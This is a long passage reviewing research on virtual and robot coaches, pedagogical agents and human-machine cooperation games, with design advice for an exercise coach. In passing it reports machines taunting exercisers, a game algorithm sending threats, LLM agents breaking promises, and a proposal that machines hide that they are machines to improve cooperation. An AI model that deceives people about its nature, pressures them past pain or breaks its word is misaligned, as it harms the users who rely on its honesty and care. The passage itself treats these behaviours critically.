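The gap may simply reflect the wording of the question about intention, which read something like "I intend to..." followed by the action each person had written down. Someone who used the form might have been agreeing to "go running", while someone who used the full chatbot was agreeing to run on Tuesday at seven from the front door. A vague plan is easier to intend than a specific one. If that explains the gap, the full chatbot may have done no harm.

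The study can't settle this because it didn't record what people did afterwards. It also can't show what accountability contributes, because everyone was asked the same question about how they would evaluate their progress later. Schimpf's group cites work by Nicky Terblanche and others in which people with a chatbot coach reached their goals about as often as people with human coaches, and more often than people who received only written information. Planning with a chatbot is therefore still worth pursuing, though there is good reason to start with the script. The coach should first check that the user wants the goal, then ask for whatever is missing from the plan, and finally let her scale it down.

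### Characters that help pupils study

On-screen characters have a longer record in schools than in gyms. The meta-analysis *Virtual Characters Help K–12 Students Learn and Improve Motivation* (2025) draws on the largest set of such studies so far. Noah Schroeder and others had circulated what appears to be an earlier version, and Zhang, Jaldi and colleagues, in *Pedagogical agent design for K-12 education*, quoted its results in 2024. Compared with lessons without a character, the average effect was g = 0.42 on learning, from 70 results, and g = 0.48 on motivation, from 47. (The statistic g is d with a correction for small samples.)

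Learning and motivation should be reported separately because a character can change one without the other. Zhang's group reviewed 44 studies that compared one character with another and found that pupils did not always learn more from the characters they preferred.

Other averages are lower. *Effectiveness of multimedia pedagogical agents*, a 2021 meta-analysis that was not limited to schools, found an average learning benefit of 0.20. *Does Artificial Intelligence-Powered Educational Agents Affect Students' Learning?*, a conference paper from April 2026, gives 0.255 for agents that use AI, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.45. In that analysis, agents built around feedback had a much higher average of 0.664, which agrees with the goal-setting study. A trial designed to detect an effect of 0.42 would have about 89 pupils per group, but it would need 392 per group to detect an effect of 0.20.

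Characters can also hinder learning. *A Comparative Assessment of Technology Acceptance and Learning Outcomes* (2024) mentions studies in which they made students lose focus and learn less. How much they distract seems to depend on how hard the pupil is already working. Zhang's group describe an experiment by Maik Beege and others in which pupils under a heavy mental load scored better with a neutral character, while those under a lighter load scored better with an enthusiastic one. In two other studies, animated characters that pointed out the important material helped pupils who knew little about the subject but not those who knew a lot. An enthusiastic character is therefore best kept for easy problems, and during hard ones it should point to the important material or stay quiet.

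### One session, line by line

The script below applies this evidence to a session of squats. The user had a sore knee last week, and her plan is three sets of ten. The coach can count, track her posture with a camera and remember Monday's results. The script is for a healthy adult, and a clinician would have to set the limits for a patient.

| Moment | What the coach says or does | The choice |
|---|---|---|
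| Before the start | "Your plan was three sets of ten. Is that still right for today? And how is your knee?" | Hold her to her own plan, but let her change it |
| First set | Squats with her at her pace and says only the numbers | Stay silent while she concentrates |
| Her heels lift on the sixth squat | "Heels down." | Correct one thing, briefly |
| End of the first set | "Ten. You kept your heels down after I mentioned it." | Praise something she did and can check |
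| Rest | Says nothing unless she speaks | Let her breathe |
| Second set: she slows at eight, reports no pain and rates her effort at 13 | "Two more, if you want them." | Push once, and leave the decision to her |
| Third set: she stops at six and rates her effort at 15 | "We'll stop there. That makes 26 today." | Don't push, and don't call it excellent |
| Any moment: she reports pain | Stops moving and counting. "Stop there. No more squats today." | End the exercise without encouragement |
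| Before she leaves | "You planned Thursday at seven. Shall I ask you on Friday how it went?" | Offer accountability and let her refuse |

Nobody has tested the script as a whole, and some lines are better supported than others. An experiment supports squatting along with her, but it included only young men. The silence during the set is based on extending the classroom results on mental load to exercise, and a bored user might prefer to chat. The company could test the lines in the same way as the coach's features, by switching each one on or off at random, except for the line about pain, which should always be on.

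For homework, the coach can keep almost the same script. It would ask which problems the pupil plans to finish, stay quiet while she works, and praise the step she got right instead of her intelligence. For medication, the coach should not push a patient who has skipped a tablet, because side effects may be the reason. It should ask why and pass the answer to someone qualified. It should alert a relative, as the robot in the six-week study alerted caregivers, only if the patient has already agreed.

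### Pressure, pain and the next squat

Pressure makes people try harder, at least for a while, which is why it needs a limit. In Haring's radar-image experiment, people kept practising for many minutes when the coach urged them to. Xu and colleagues at Eindhoven describe exercise robots that went further. One asked people doing squats "Can you even make it?" and another scolded squash players. Xu and colleagues take the squat study as a sign that negative comments can motivate people, and suggest more research on such comments.

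An exercise company has little to gain from a coach that taunts users. A taunt might produce three more squats today, but the user can switch the coach off tomorrow, which a single-session study would miss. Taunting also punishes users for stopping, even when they should stop.

The Köhler effect carries the same danger, though the pressure is friendlier, because people are reluctant to end the set first and a program never gets tired. In the squat experiment, the student always stopped before the partner. To protect participants, Wang's group asked about effort every two minutes and ended the session when the rating reached 15. A commercial coach needs that rule too, but it isn't enough, because a knee can hurt long before the user is out of breath.

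So a report of pain should end the set for both partners and leave their joint score unchanged. The partner could also sometimes stop first, to make stopping seem normal. If the coach runs on a language model, enforcing the pain rule should not be left to the model. Schimpf's group found that language models tend to drift in long structured conversations, so they used a fixed program to control the current step and check the model's requests to move on. A similar program could monitor for a stop button press or any mention of pain, and immediately take over from the model.

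Before a virtual exercise coach goes on sale, testers should report pain at random points in several hundred sessions, both clearly and in vague terms such as "my knee feels funny". If the coach even once urges a tester to continue, with a reply such as "just two more", it isn't ready to sell, even if it helps other users do more squats.

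## Keeping people engaged over weeks and months

Suppose a customer uses the exercise coach at home every day in the first week but only twice in the sixth. She may have lost interest once it was no longer new, found that it doesn't help, or learned to exercise without it. Her usage log looks the same in all three cases, but the company should respond differently to each.

A novelty effect is interest that comes from newness and fades with use. In *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter gave robot vacuum cleaners to 30 households and followed the households for six months, because little was known about what people do once the novelty has gone.

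### Telling faded novelty from lost value

For this, the company needs to record each week how often people use the coach, how many have stopped using it, and how much they exercise, with or without it. It also needs the same exercise record from a control group, since people may exercise less in winter regardless of the coach.

| Use per week | Drop-out | Exercise, relative to the control group | Likely explanation |
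|---|---|---|---|
| Falls, then levels off | Low after the first weeks | Stays higher | The novelty has faded and the useful part remains |
| Keeps falling | Keeps rising | Falls back | The coach has lost its value, or never had much |
| Keeps falling | Rises | Stays higher | Users no longer need the coach |
| Stays high | Low | Never rises | The coach entertains people without helping them |

Drop-out can make usage figures misleading. If 100 customers start with three sessions a week and 60 quit, the remaining 40 may still average three. The average across all 100 has then fallen to 1.2 sessions, which is the figure to report.

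A warm AI can be more engaging than a cold one without seeming more helpful. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship, and others cold and formal. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of helpfulness barely differed at any stage.

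Only about half of that narrowing came from people tiring of the warm versions, and the rest came from people growing to like the cold ones. The researchers would have missed this without the cold versions for comparison.

*Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) describes a similar difference between playful and practical uses of a home robot for school-related family activities. Families used the robot less as the novelty wore off, but one fairly typical family kept up the core activities better than the jokes and dances.

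### A robot, a computer and a paper log

In the best-known long-term study of a robot coach, *Robots at Home*, Kidd and Breazeal (2008) recruited 45 people aged 18 to 72 who wanted to lose weight. A third received Autom, a countertop robot with a moving head, eyes that followed the user, a voice and a touch screen. Another third received a computer with the same software and touch screen, and the rest received a paper log based on one from a hospital weight clinic. Kidd and Breazeal asked everyone to record their food and exercise at least once a day for four weeks, after which they could choose to continue for another two weeks.

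| | Robot | Computer | Paper log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average days of use | 50.6 | 36.2 | 26.7 |
| Body weight lost | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

People used the robot significantly longer than the computer or the paper log. The abstract's figure of "nearly twice as long" is correct for the paper log, but people used the robot 40 per cent longer than the computer. The computer had no voice, so a talking computer might have done as well as the robot.

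The average of 50.6 days is longer than the six-week study because people kept using their robots after it ended, so it may depend partly on how soon the researchers collected the robots. The published statistics also imply that the comparison covered only about 33 of the 45 people. If the missing people were mostly those who gave up early, the averages are too high.

Weight loss did not differ significantly between groups. Excluding one person who gained ten pounds, the robot group lost 3.2 per cent on average, but the difference was still not significant. Kidd and Breazeal had predicted this, arguing that longer use would take much more than six weeks to affect weight.

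The robot also checked whether the relationship was going badly. Each day it asked two of eight questions about how well it and the user were working together. From the ninth day, it compared the average of the last eight answers with the average of the previous eight. If the average had dropped by more than 25 points on a 600-point scale, the robot tried to repair the relationship by talking about it. The paper codes strong agreement as 0, so the rule as printed would start a repair when the relationship improved. The software presumably scored the answers the other way round. The paper doesn't report whether these repairs kept anyone from quitting.

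### Laura and the working alliance

Those eight questions came from research on psychotherapy. In a working alliance, a helper and the person being helped agree on goals and tasks and share a bond. Patients with a stronger alliance tend to do better in therapy, so designers hoped that an alliance with a machine would have the same effect.

Bickmore and Picard, in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, tested this in 2005 with Laura, an animated exercise adviser. They randomly assigned 101 people to three groups for a month. Everyone had a pedometer, progress charts and pages of advice about walking. Two groups also talked to Laura for about ten minutes a day, choosing their replies from a menu.

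In one of those groups, Laura behaved like someone building a relationship. She made small talk and jokes, asked how people felt, sympathised, and mentioned the time since their last conversation. She also spoke to people as a friend would, checked how they were getting on together, moved closer on the screen, and nodded and gestured more. In the other group, she kept to the task. The researchers phased in the friendly behaviour over the first seven conversations because alliances between therapists and clients usually settle by about the seventh session.

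They measured the alliance on days 7 and 27 with the Working Alliance Inventory, which has 36 statements and gives average scores for bond, task and goal on a seven-point scale. One bond statement is "My relationship with Laura is very important to me." The task score covers whether her requests make sense to the user, and the goal score covers whether she understands what the user wants to achieve.

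| Measure | Friendly Laura | Businesslike Laura | No Laura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond, day 27 | 4.64 | 4.33 | |
| Agreement on tasks, day 27 | 5.21 | 5.11 | |
| Agreement on goals, day 27 | 4.86 | 4.86 | |
| Wish to continue with Laura, day 30 | 2.52 | 2.04 | |
| Chose a sentimental goodbye | 69% | 35% | |
| Days a week with over 30 minutes of activity, last week | 6.22 | 6.25 | 5.32 |
| Steps a day, last week | 9,523 | 10,435 | 9,052 |
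| Active days a week, second week after Laura left | 3.67 | 3.88 | 3.08 |

The friendly Laura improved the bond but not the other two parts of the alliance. The bond result is weaker than it looks, because the paper reports a t of 2.26 but a simple test on the published averages gives about 1.2, which is not significant. People's wish to continue and their choice of goodbye are stronger evidence that they had become fonder of her.

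They did not exercise more. Bickmore and Picard suggest that a bond may not be enough, and that Laura needed to negotiate more about tasks and goals. That would fit the evidence that a plain script improved people's plans without making them feel accompanied.

Laura may have helped the least active people. Among them, participants in the two Laura groups averaged 5.66 active days in the final week, compared with 3.36 for those without her. But the researchers chose this subgroup only after finding that many participants were already active, and the result supports having an adviser, whether or not she is friendly.

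### More conversations, fewer steps

Many of Laura's users complained that she repeated herself, and a few said this made them less motivated to exercise. Bickmore and two colleagues followed this up in two experiments published in 2010. A standing group of people aged 55 and over talked to an on-screen exercise counsellor at home, wore pedometers, and received a dollar for each day they completed a conversation.

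In the first experiment, 24 people talked to either a counsellor who always used the same words in the same order or one who varied the wording, the order of topics and the background picture. After a few months, those still taking part switched to the other version. People were more likely to talk to the varied counsellor on any given day and were keener to continue. But they walked an estimated 848 more steps a day with the repetitive counsellor, an advantage that shrank over time.

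The second experiment tested backstories on 26 people for up to 37 days. The counsellor told the same stories as if they were either about her own life or about a friend's. People enjoyed the stories more and talked to her more often when she presented them as her own. They did not rate her as more dishonest, but again they walked less.

In both experiments, use and exercise moved in opposite directions. Perhaps people took an entertaining counsellor less seriously, or fixed phrases helped them form a habit. Both experiments were small, and the second result may partly reflect who happened to be in each group. Still, they are good reason not to use the number of conversations as a measure of how much people walk.

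### Six ways to keep up a relationship

Bickmore and Picard turned on all of Laura's friendly behaviours at once, so their experiment cannot show which ones mattered. Other evidence on the individual methods is patchy.

Laura's software stored what people told her, so if a user said she liked exercising with a friend, Laura could ask about it another day. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, however, giving the AI access to past conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. Memory is probably more useful to the exercise coach for adapting the programme to a sore knee than for making the coach more appealing.

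An agent can also attach its memories to the wrong person. *RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes a coffee robot that recognised returning customers by the email address they typed. The addresses proved unreliable, so the researchers had to work out from video who had come back. A coach in a shared living room could easily confuse the people who live there, for example by asking a husband about his wife's knee.

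**Greetings and farewells** can connect one conversation to the next. Kidd and Breazeal had Autom choose its greeting by the time of day and the gap since the last conversation. Laura ended by asking when they could next meet. Arranging the next conversation is probably the useful part of that farewell, and it is quite different from trying to stop someone leaving.

Bickmore and Picard describe an earlier experiment in which 31 people talked to a virtual estate agent while a hidden person helped control its replies. Small talk increased trust among extroverts and had no effect on introverts, so the coach should let users skip small talk.

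**Empathy.** When a user told Laura she wasn't feeling great, Laura said she was sorry to hear it and invited her to say more. This was safe because users chose their replies from a menu, so Laura could not misunderstand them. A coach that accepts free speech can offer sympathy for something the user didn't say. The appeal of emotional conversation may also fade. Kirk's group randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics, and the personal conversations were more likeable at first but less helpful over the whole month.

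**Varied wording** stops people from predicting the next line. Given the 2010 results, the coach could vary its greetings and comments on progress but keep its instructions fixed. An instruction like "Heels down" works better as a familiar signal than reworded each time, though nobody has tested varying some lines while keeping others fixed.

**Shared history.** Shared history is what the user and the coach have done together, while memory stores facts. Bickmore and Picard cite research showing that people can most reliably tell whether two speakers are friends or strangers by how the pair talk about their past, their future and what they both know. The coach could say, "On your first day you stopped at six. Today you did 26." The user can check that, so it also works as honest praise. Robots mentioned a shared context or earlier conversations in only three of the 39 studies that Xu and colleagues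 reviewed, compared with five in which they used people's names and five in which they showed empathy.

### What language models changed

Laura had 30 scripted conversations, and her users noticed the repetition. Language models have largely solved this problem because they can word every conversation differently and answer questions nobody planned for. But the 2010 experiments suggest that reducing repetition makes people talk more without making them exercise more.

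Recent field studies are mostly too short or too small to show whether newer characters hold people's interest:

- Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*, tested a robot for therapy homework on 103 people in a laboratory, but only four used it at home for six weeks.
- *Bloom* (2025) describes a four-week randomised study of an exercise coach with 54 people, in which the control group had the same app without the language model. That is the comparison a company needs, but two groups of 27 can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.76.
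- Pineda and colleagues ran their coffee robot for 12 days and served 108 customers.
- *ELLA* (2026) reports on a storytelling robot that families had for eight days, which its designers say is too short to judge lasting engagement or habits.

Some older systems, such as the rehabilitation robot in Xu's review, ran for much longer, and one older adult in Bickmore's group stayed for 572 days.

One hint that a body may help hold attention comes from *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, a 2025 study in which people did therapy exercises with a language model for two weeks, through either a robot or a chatbot. The share of actively engaged answers rose with the robot and fell with the chatbot. But the robot may still have been a novelty after two weeks, so the result needs repeating over months.

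### What twice as much use is worth

Suppose the company runs an eight-week trial. People with a plain app use it on 12 of the 56 days, and people with the character use theirs on 24. Both groups exercise for 30 minutes on each day they use it. The company could advertise that the character doubles exercise, from 360 minutes to 720.

That is true only if people do nothing on the other days. If they manage 20 minutes on those days anyway, the totals are:

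- Plain app: (12 × 30) + (44 × 20) = 1,240 minutes
- Character: (24 × 30) + (32 × 20) = 1,360 minutes

The gain is now about 10 per cent. In general,

extra exercise = extra days of use × (exercise on a day with the product − exercise on a day without it)

In this example, the gain is 12 × (30 − 20), or 120 minutes. If people would have exercised just as much without the product, the gain is zero however often they use it. The ten-minute difference may overstate the app's effect, because people may open the app on days when they already intend to exercise. The company should avoid this problem by comparing each group's total exercise over all 56 days.

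The dieting study shows how use can rise without a visible change in health. Robot users kept recording for 14.4 days longer than computer users. If each extra day led someone to eat 100 kilocalories less, the total would be 1,440 kilocalories, or about 0.19 kilograms of fat at the usual rough figure of 7,700 kilocalories per kilogram. For someone who weighs 90 kilograms, that is 0.2 per cent of body weight.

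That happens to be the gap between the robot and computer groups, but it is weak evidence because, with about 11 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. The results are consistent with a small benefit, no benefit or slight harm. The paper-log group lost the most weight after the fewest days of use. Kidd and Breazeal call longer use an indicator of longer-term success, but someone would have to weigh people again after a year to establish that.

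### When to fade the character out

When the month with Laura ended, people's activity dropped sharply within two weeks, and 63 per cent of those who finished the study were no more active than before it began. Bickmore and Picard suggest weaning people off. They also point out that an automated adviser is so cheap that there may be no reason to stop using one.

*Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 40 autistic children aged five to nine who already had a small talking robot at home. Half kept it, and the families of the other half put it away for eight weeks. Social motivation, as rated by parents or guardians, rose from 32.8 to 41.2 in the children without the robot and fell from 35.1 to 30.2 in those who kept it. The children without it also got better at reading emotions from pictures of eyes, but anxiety fell only among those who kept it.

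The adults knew which group their child was in, which may have influenced their ratings. Eleven of the 18 families who completed the study without the robot also reported doing more together, such as reading or playing outside, which may explain much of the benefit. The trial is most useful for its method of taking the character away to see whether people can manage without it. *Beyond Usability* (2026), also on autistic children and home robots, goes further and defines success as a system's "ability to become unnecessary".

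For an exercise coach, that is a sensible goal. A user who plans three sessions a week could go through these stages:

| Stage | What the coach does | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Coached | Joins every session | She completes at least 10 of 12 planned sessions in each of two four-week periods |
| Reduced | Joins one session a week for four weeks | She completes at most one session fewer than in the previous period |
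| Silent | Says nothing for four weeks, while a motion sensor counts | She again completes at most one session fewer |
| Finished | Checks once, three months later | She is still exercising |

If she falls further behind, the coach should ask whether she has been ill or away. If she hasn't, it should go back one stage. A useful test takes at least about four weeks, because in a single week one missed session looks like a drop of a third. If her exercise hasn't risen after eight coached weeks, the company should change the programme or tell her that the coach isn't helping, even if she enjoys the conversations.

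These thresholds are untested judgements. The company could test them by taking users who qualify for the second stage, randomly choosing whether each one's coach is faded out or kept, and comparing how much the two groups exercise three months later. Detecting a loss of one session a month would again take about 251 people per group. Some users should not go through the stages, such as patients who rely on the character to remember their medication or people whose anxiety returns without it.

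The company loses a subscriber every time fading works, so it should settle the rule before launch, when nobody yet has a revenue target that depends on keeping people who no longer need the coach.

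## Gaining cooperation and compliance

So far, the exercise coach has only asked its user to do things for her own good. Suppose it also manages a squat rack that several gym members share. It asks her to finish on time so that the next member can start, and promises to hurry others along when she is waiting. If she gives up the rack when she would rather do another set, she is cooperating, which means acting for a joint benefit even though acting selfishly would benefit her more.

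Compliance means the user does what the coach asks, whoever benefits. Persuasion means the coach changes what she thinks. The coach might convince her that sharing the rack is fair without getting her to give it up, or might nag her until she gives it up with her opinion unchanged. An experiment on compliance, persuasion or cooperation is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

### Why a promise can change the best choice

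Researchers often study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. These are typical payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 points each | 0 for the player, 5 for the partner |
| Player defects | 5 for the player, 0 for the partner | 1 point each |

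In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, yet two defectors end up with less than two cooperators.

Repetition can change the best choice. Suppose the partner cooperates until the player defects once, and then defects forever. Let w be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − w) points on average. Defecting from the start earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good when

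w ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

At w = 0.6, for instance, cooperating earns 7.5 points and defecting earns 6.5.

But the player rarely knows what the partner is like, and it might always defect. Cooperating with such a partner in the first round earns 0 instead of 1, after which the player defects too. So at w = 0.6, cooperating gains a point if the partner is unforgiving and loses a point if it always defects. Cooperating is the better choice only if the player thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the partner will return cooperation. A promise that raises this belief from 40 to 60 per cent changes the best choice without changing the payoffs. A face can do the same, but only if it changes what the player expects the partner to do.

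An agent can seem too kind. A player whose partner forgives everything earns 5 points a round by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If a gentle coach never enforces its side of the bargain, perhaps nobody will leave the rack on time.

### Talking helps more than a face

In *A prisoner's dilemma experiment on cooperation with people and human-like computers* (1996), Sara Kiesler, Lee Sproull and Keith Waters tested how promises and human-likeness affect cooperation. Participants played with a person, a text-only computer or a more human-like computer. After a discussion before the first round, most participants proposed cooperating. They kept their promises as often with the text-only computer as with a person, but less often with the more human-like one. With all three kinds of partner, cooperation dropped sharply when the partner avoided discussion. Synthetic faces and voices were crude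 in 1996, so a modern character might do better, but this result is no reason for designers to expect a face to help.

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) studied how talk affects cooperation. They compared 25 algorithms for repeated games and chose S++, which performed best overall. When S++ played with people, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. The researchers then added "cheap talk", which let players send free, non-binding messages from a fixed list. In the final study, 66 people played three games on a screen that didn't show whether their partner was a person or the algorithm. Cheap talk doubled the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated, both for pairs of people and for people paired with the algorithm.

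The talking algorithm sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise. But it usually kept its promises, because it based its messages on what it planned to do, and it tended to stay cooperative once both sides had started cooperating. Many people broke promises or defected after a run of cooperation, and those who abandoned cooperation almost always earned less as a result.

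*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* notes that the same algorithm often fails to win people's cooperation without talk. In another prisoner's dilemma, *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022) found that when a partner proposed cooperating and kept its word, about 60 to 80 per cent of people committed to cooperating and did so. It made no difference whether the partner was human or AI.

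### The cost of admitting to being a machine

Crandall's players did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues measured how much that mattered. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or S++, the version that cannot talk. The researchers told about half the participants the truth about their partner and told the others the opposite.

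People cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with the bot and 41 per cent with a person. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they knew the bot was a bot, which removed its advantage. They also cooperated less with human partners whom the researchers had labelled as bots. The label made no reliable difference in the first round, but it did by the second and third, whatever the partner had done so far, and the bot's later behaviour did not win people over. The researchers told another 190 people that they would be better off treating the bot as a human, but this didn't help either.

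The bot's own algorithm, S++, may have caused some of the drop in cooperation. S++ adjusts its expected payoff to match its recent payoffs. When bots were openly labelled, their partners defected more, which lowered the expected payoff and made the bots less likely to try for mutual cooperation. A designer could make the algorithm keep trying for longer, though the experiment did not test that.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people might agree to let machines hide what they are to improve cooperation, much as orchestras audition musicians behind a screen. They acknowledge that a machine cannot ask someone's permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine. The comparison is also limited because a jury facing a screen knows the musician's identity is hidden, whereas half the players in this experiment believed something false. Where the law requires disclosure,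 companies cannot let their machines pass as human.

### Trusted, then exploited

Distrust as an explanation for the penalty does not fit the results of a series of games by Jurgis Karpus and others. In *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human and then took advantage of it. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans from the earlier work.

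One game was the prisoner's dilemma, played once. In the other, the Trust game, the first player can take a guaranteed 30 points for each player or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and keeping 100 while the first player gets nothing. The table shows how many people made the cooperative choice.

| Choice | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
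|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player trusts the second | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Second player returns the trust | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

People in both countries trusted the AI at least as readily as a person. The American second players already knew that the AI had trusted them, so they faced no risk from it, and two thirds kept the 100 points. Americans who had exploited an AI in either game reported little guilt (0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6), while Japanese participants who had done so reported more (2.5).

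The gap between 66 and 56 per cent in Japan was not significant, but the groups were too small to rule out some exploitation there. The evidence that Japan and the United States differ is stronger, because a direct comparison across both games was significant, but it does not show why they differ. Karpus and colleagues discuss Japan's animist traditions, but also cite surveys in which Japanese people viewed robots less favourably than Westerners did. They collected the Japanese data in 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot.

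Exploiting software may also seem harmless because nobody loses money. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, tested this with 1,198 people. Participants returned a machine's kindness much more when they knew a person would receive its earnings than when they knew nobody would. More than 160 earlier studies differed widely in what participants were told about who received the earnings, which probably explains some of their conflicting results.

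People may therefore do things for another person at a machine's request that they would not do for the machine itself. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, and that it also out-persuaded debate champions. The study compared AI with people, so it does not show whether a face or a body would make an AI more persuasive.

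### Fair machines do better than kind ones

Language models can negotiate in ordinary sentences, which S++ could not do. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ability removes the penalty agents face when people know they are machines. The 1,152 participants, all students in China, played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each time, exchanging messages before every choice. Some played with other students and the rest with GPT-4 agents. The researchers gave each agent one of three characters. A cooperative agent tried to maximise the joint result, a selfish one put its own result first, and a fair one balanced the two while slightly favouring itself.

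In the groups that knew what their partners were, people cooperated about as much with fair agents as with other people (d = −0.11, not significant). They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agents, and less still with the selfish ones. With about 144 people per group, the experiment could have missed a drop in cooperation of up to roughly d = 0.3. The main results were the same in groups told only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans", a condition much closer to the orchestra's screen.

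Participants rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy and likeable than people but still defected against them more. The best predictor of whether someone cooperated was how much they thought other participants were cooperating. In the group with cooperative agents, some participants expected other participants to return the agents' cooperation, and some expected them to exploit it.

The fair agents occasionally broke their promises, and people cooperated most with agents that broke a few. This correlation is not a good reason to program a coach to break promises, because the agents also differed in character, and the fair ones mostly broke their word to avoid risk or an unequal result. A machine can guard against those outcomes without breaking its word by making its promise conditional from the start, as in "I'll cooperate if you do."

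Talk may not be the reason the ten-point penalty from 2019 disappeared, because the two experiments also differed in country, in whether partners stayed the same, and in how the machines chose their moves. A harder test would be to run the fair agents in the United States, where people exploited machines most readily in Karpus's games.

### Averages over many studies

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared a machine with a human partner who performed equally well. Its averages use 468 effect sizes from 146 of those studies. In the table, a negative number means a weaker response to the machine.

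| Response | Studies | Average difference (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping and sharing | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Moral behaviour and feelings, such as guilt | 8 | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Social presence | 9 | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 |
| Choices in strategic games | 13 | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 |
| Behaviour that shows trust | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Task performance | 23 | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |

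The claim that people treat machines worse is therefore too broad. People rely on a machine and work with it about as well as they do with a person, but they are less generous to it. The same split appeared within the Trust game, where people trusted the AI when they played first and exploited it when they played second. Averaging such different roles may partly explain why the overall difference in strategic games is so small. The row for helping and sharing is based on only nine studies, though their results agree fairly well.

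People judge machines less favourably when they imagine an interaction than when they have one. In studies that described an interaction on paper, people rated a machine's rapport, empathy and similar qualities 0.71 standard deviations below a human's. When they interacted with the machine, they rated it 0.08 standard deviations above a human, which was not a significant difference. If the company surveys gym members about a machine coach that will manage the squat rack, it will probably get more negative answers than it would after members had used the coach for a month.

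A narrower meta-analysis by Felnhofer, Knaust, Weiss and colleagues covered 20 virtual-reality studies with 911 people. It compared figures that participants thought a person controlled with figures they thought a computer controlled. Believing in a human controller raised social presence (g = 0.65) and improved opinions of the figure (g = 0.30), but had no significant effect on behaviour. The researchers interpret this as evidence that automatic behaviour doesn't depend on the belief. That is compatible with the disclosure penalty found in 2019, because deciding whether to defect over 50 rounds is hardly automatic.

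Customers show a similar gap between opinion and action. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) combined 943 effect sizes from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms in marketing. People were often sceptical of the machines but chose and bought from them much as they did from human staff. However, customers buy things for their own benefit, so sales figures cannot show whether they would give up something, such as a squat rack, for someone else.

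### Robots that give orders

Humans have usually gained more compliance than robots in experiments. In the radar-image task described earlier, coaches used prompts adapted from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s to urge people to continue. The last prompt was "it is absolutely essential that you continue with practice." Haring and colleagues repeated the task with 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, expecting that military training and a larger robot might increase compliance.

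| Coach, all in the room | Cadets | Extra practice after first asking to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 20 | 1,656 seconds |
| Modified Roomba, a disc-shaped robot | 27 | 685 seconds |
| Nao, a small humanoid | 23 | 527 seconds |
| Baxter, a humanoid about six feet tall | 21 | 469 seconds |

The differences between the robots were not significant. Groups this small can reliably reveal only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, but there was no sign that people obeyed a tall or human-like robot more. Cadets practised for about as long as the civilians had. All the robots used the same voice and words, which may matter more than their shape.

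When a robot coached them, people who had asked to stop kept working carefully at the tedious task for another eight to eleven minutes. But an experimenter had assigned the coach to them, and no group practised without a coach, so some of the extra time may reflect obedience to the experimenter or a wish to do well in the test, rather than the robots' authority.

A robot can also give orders to enforce rules. In *"No Chit Chat!" A Warning From a Physical Versus Virtual Robot Invigilator*, Ahmad and Refik (2022) had 26 people take two short programming quizzes in pairs, one supervised by a Nao robot and the other by an on-screen version of it. Each person had the answers to the other's quiz, and more correct answers earned a larger voucher. The invigilator warned people who talked or looked at their neighbour's paper.

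People talked about twice as often with the on-screen version as with the robot (1.54 times against 0.73). Few people tried to cheat with either version (about five with the on-screen version and three with the robot), and the difference was not significant. Ahmad and Refik also report that talking rose with the virtual invigilator's warnings. The system issues a warning whenever it detects talking, so this correlation is expected and is not evidence that the warnings backfired. Nobody took a quiz without an invigilator, so it is unclear whether either version prevented cheating. In an earlier study by Omar Mubin and others, children supervised by a Nao robot did not cheat but chatted a lot.

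### Peer pressure and a plea

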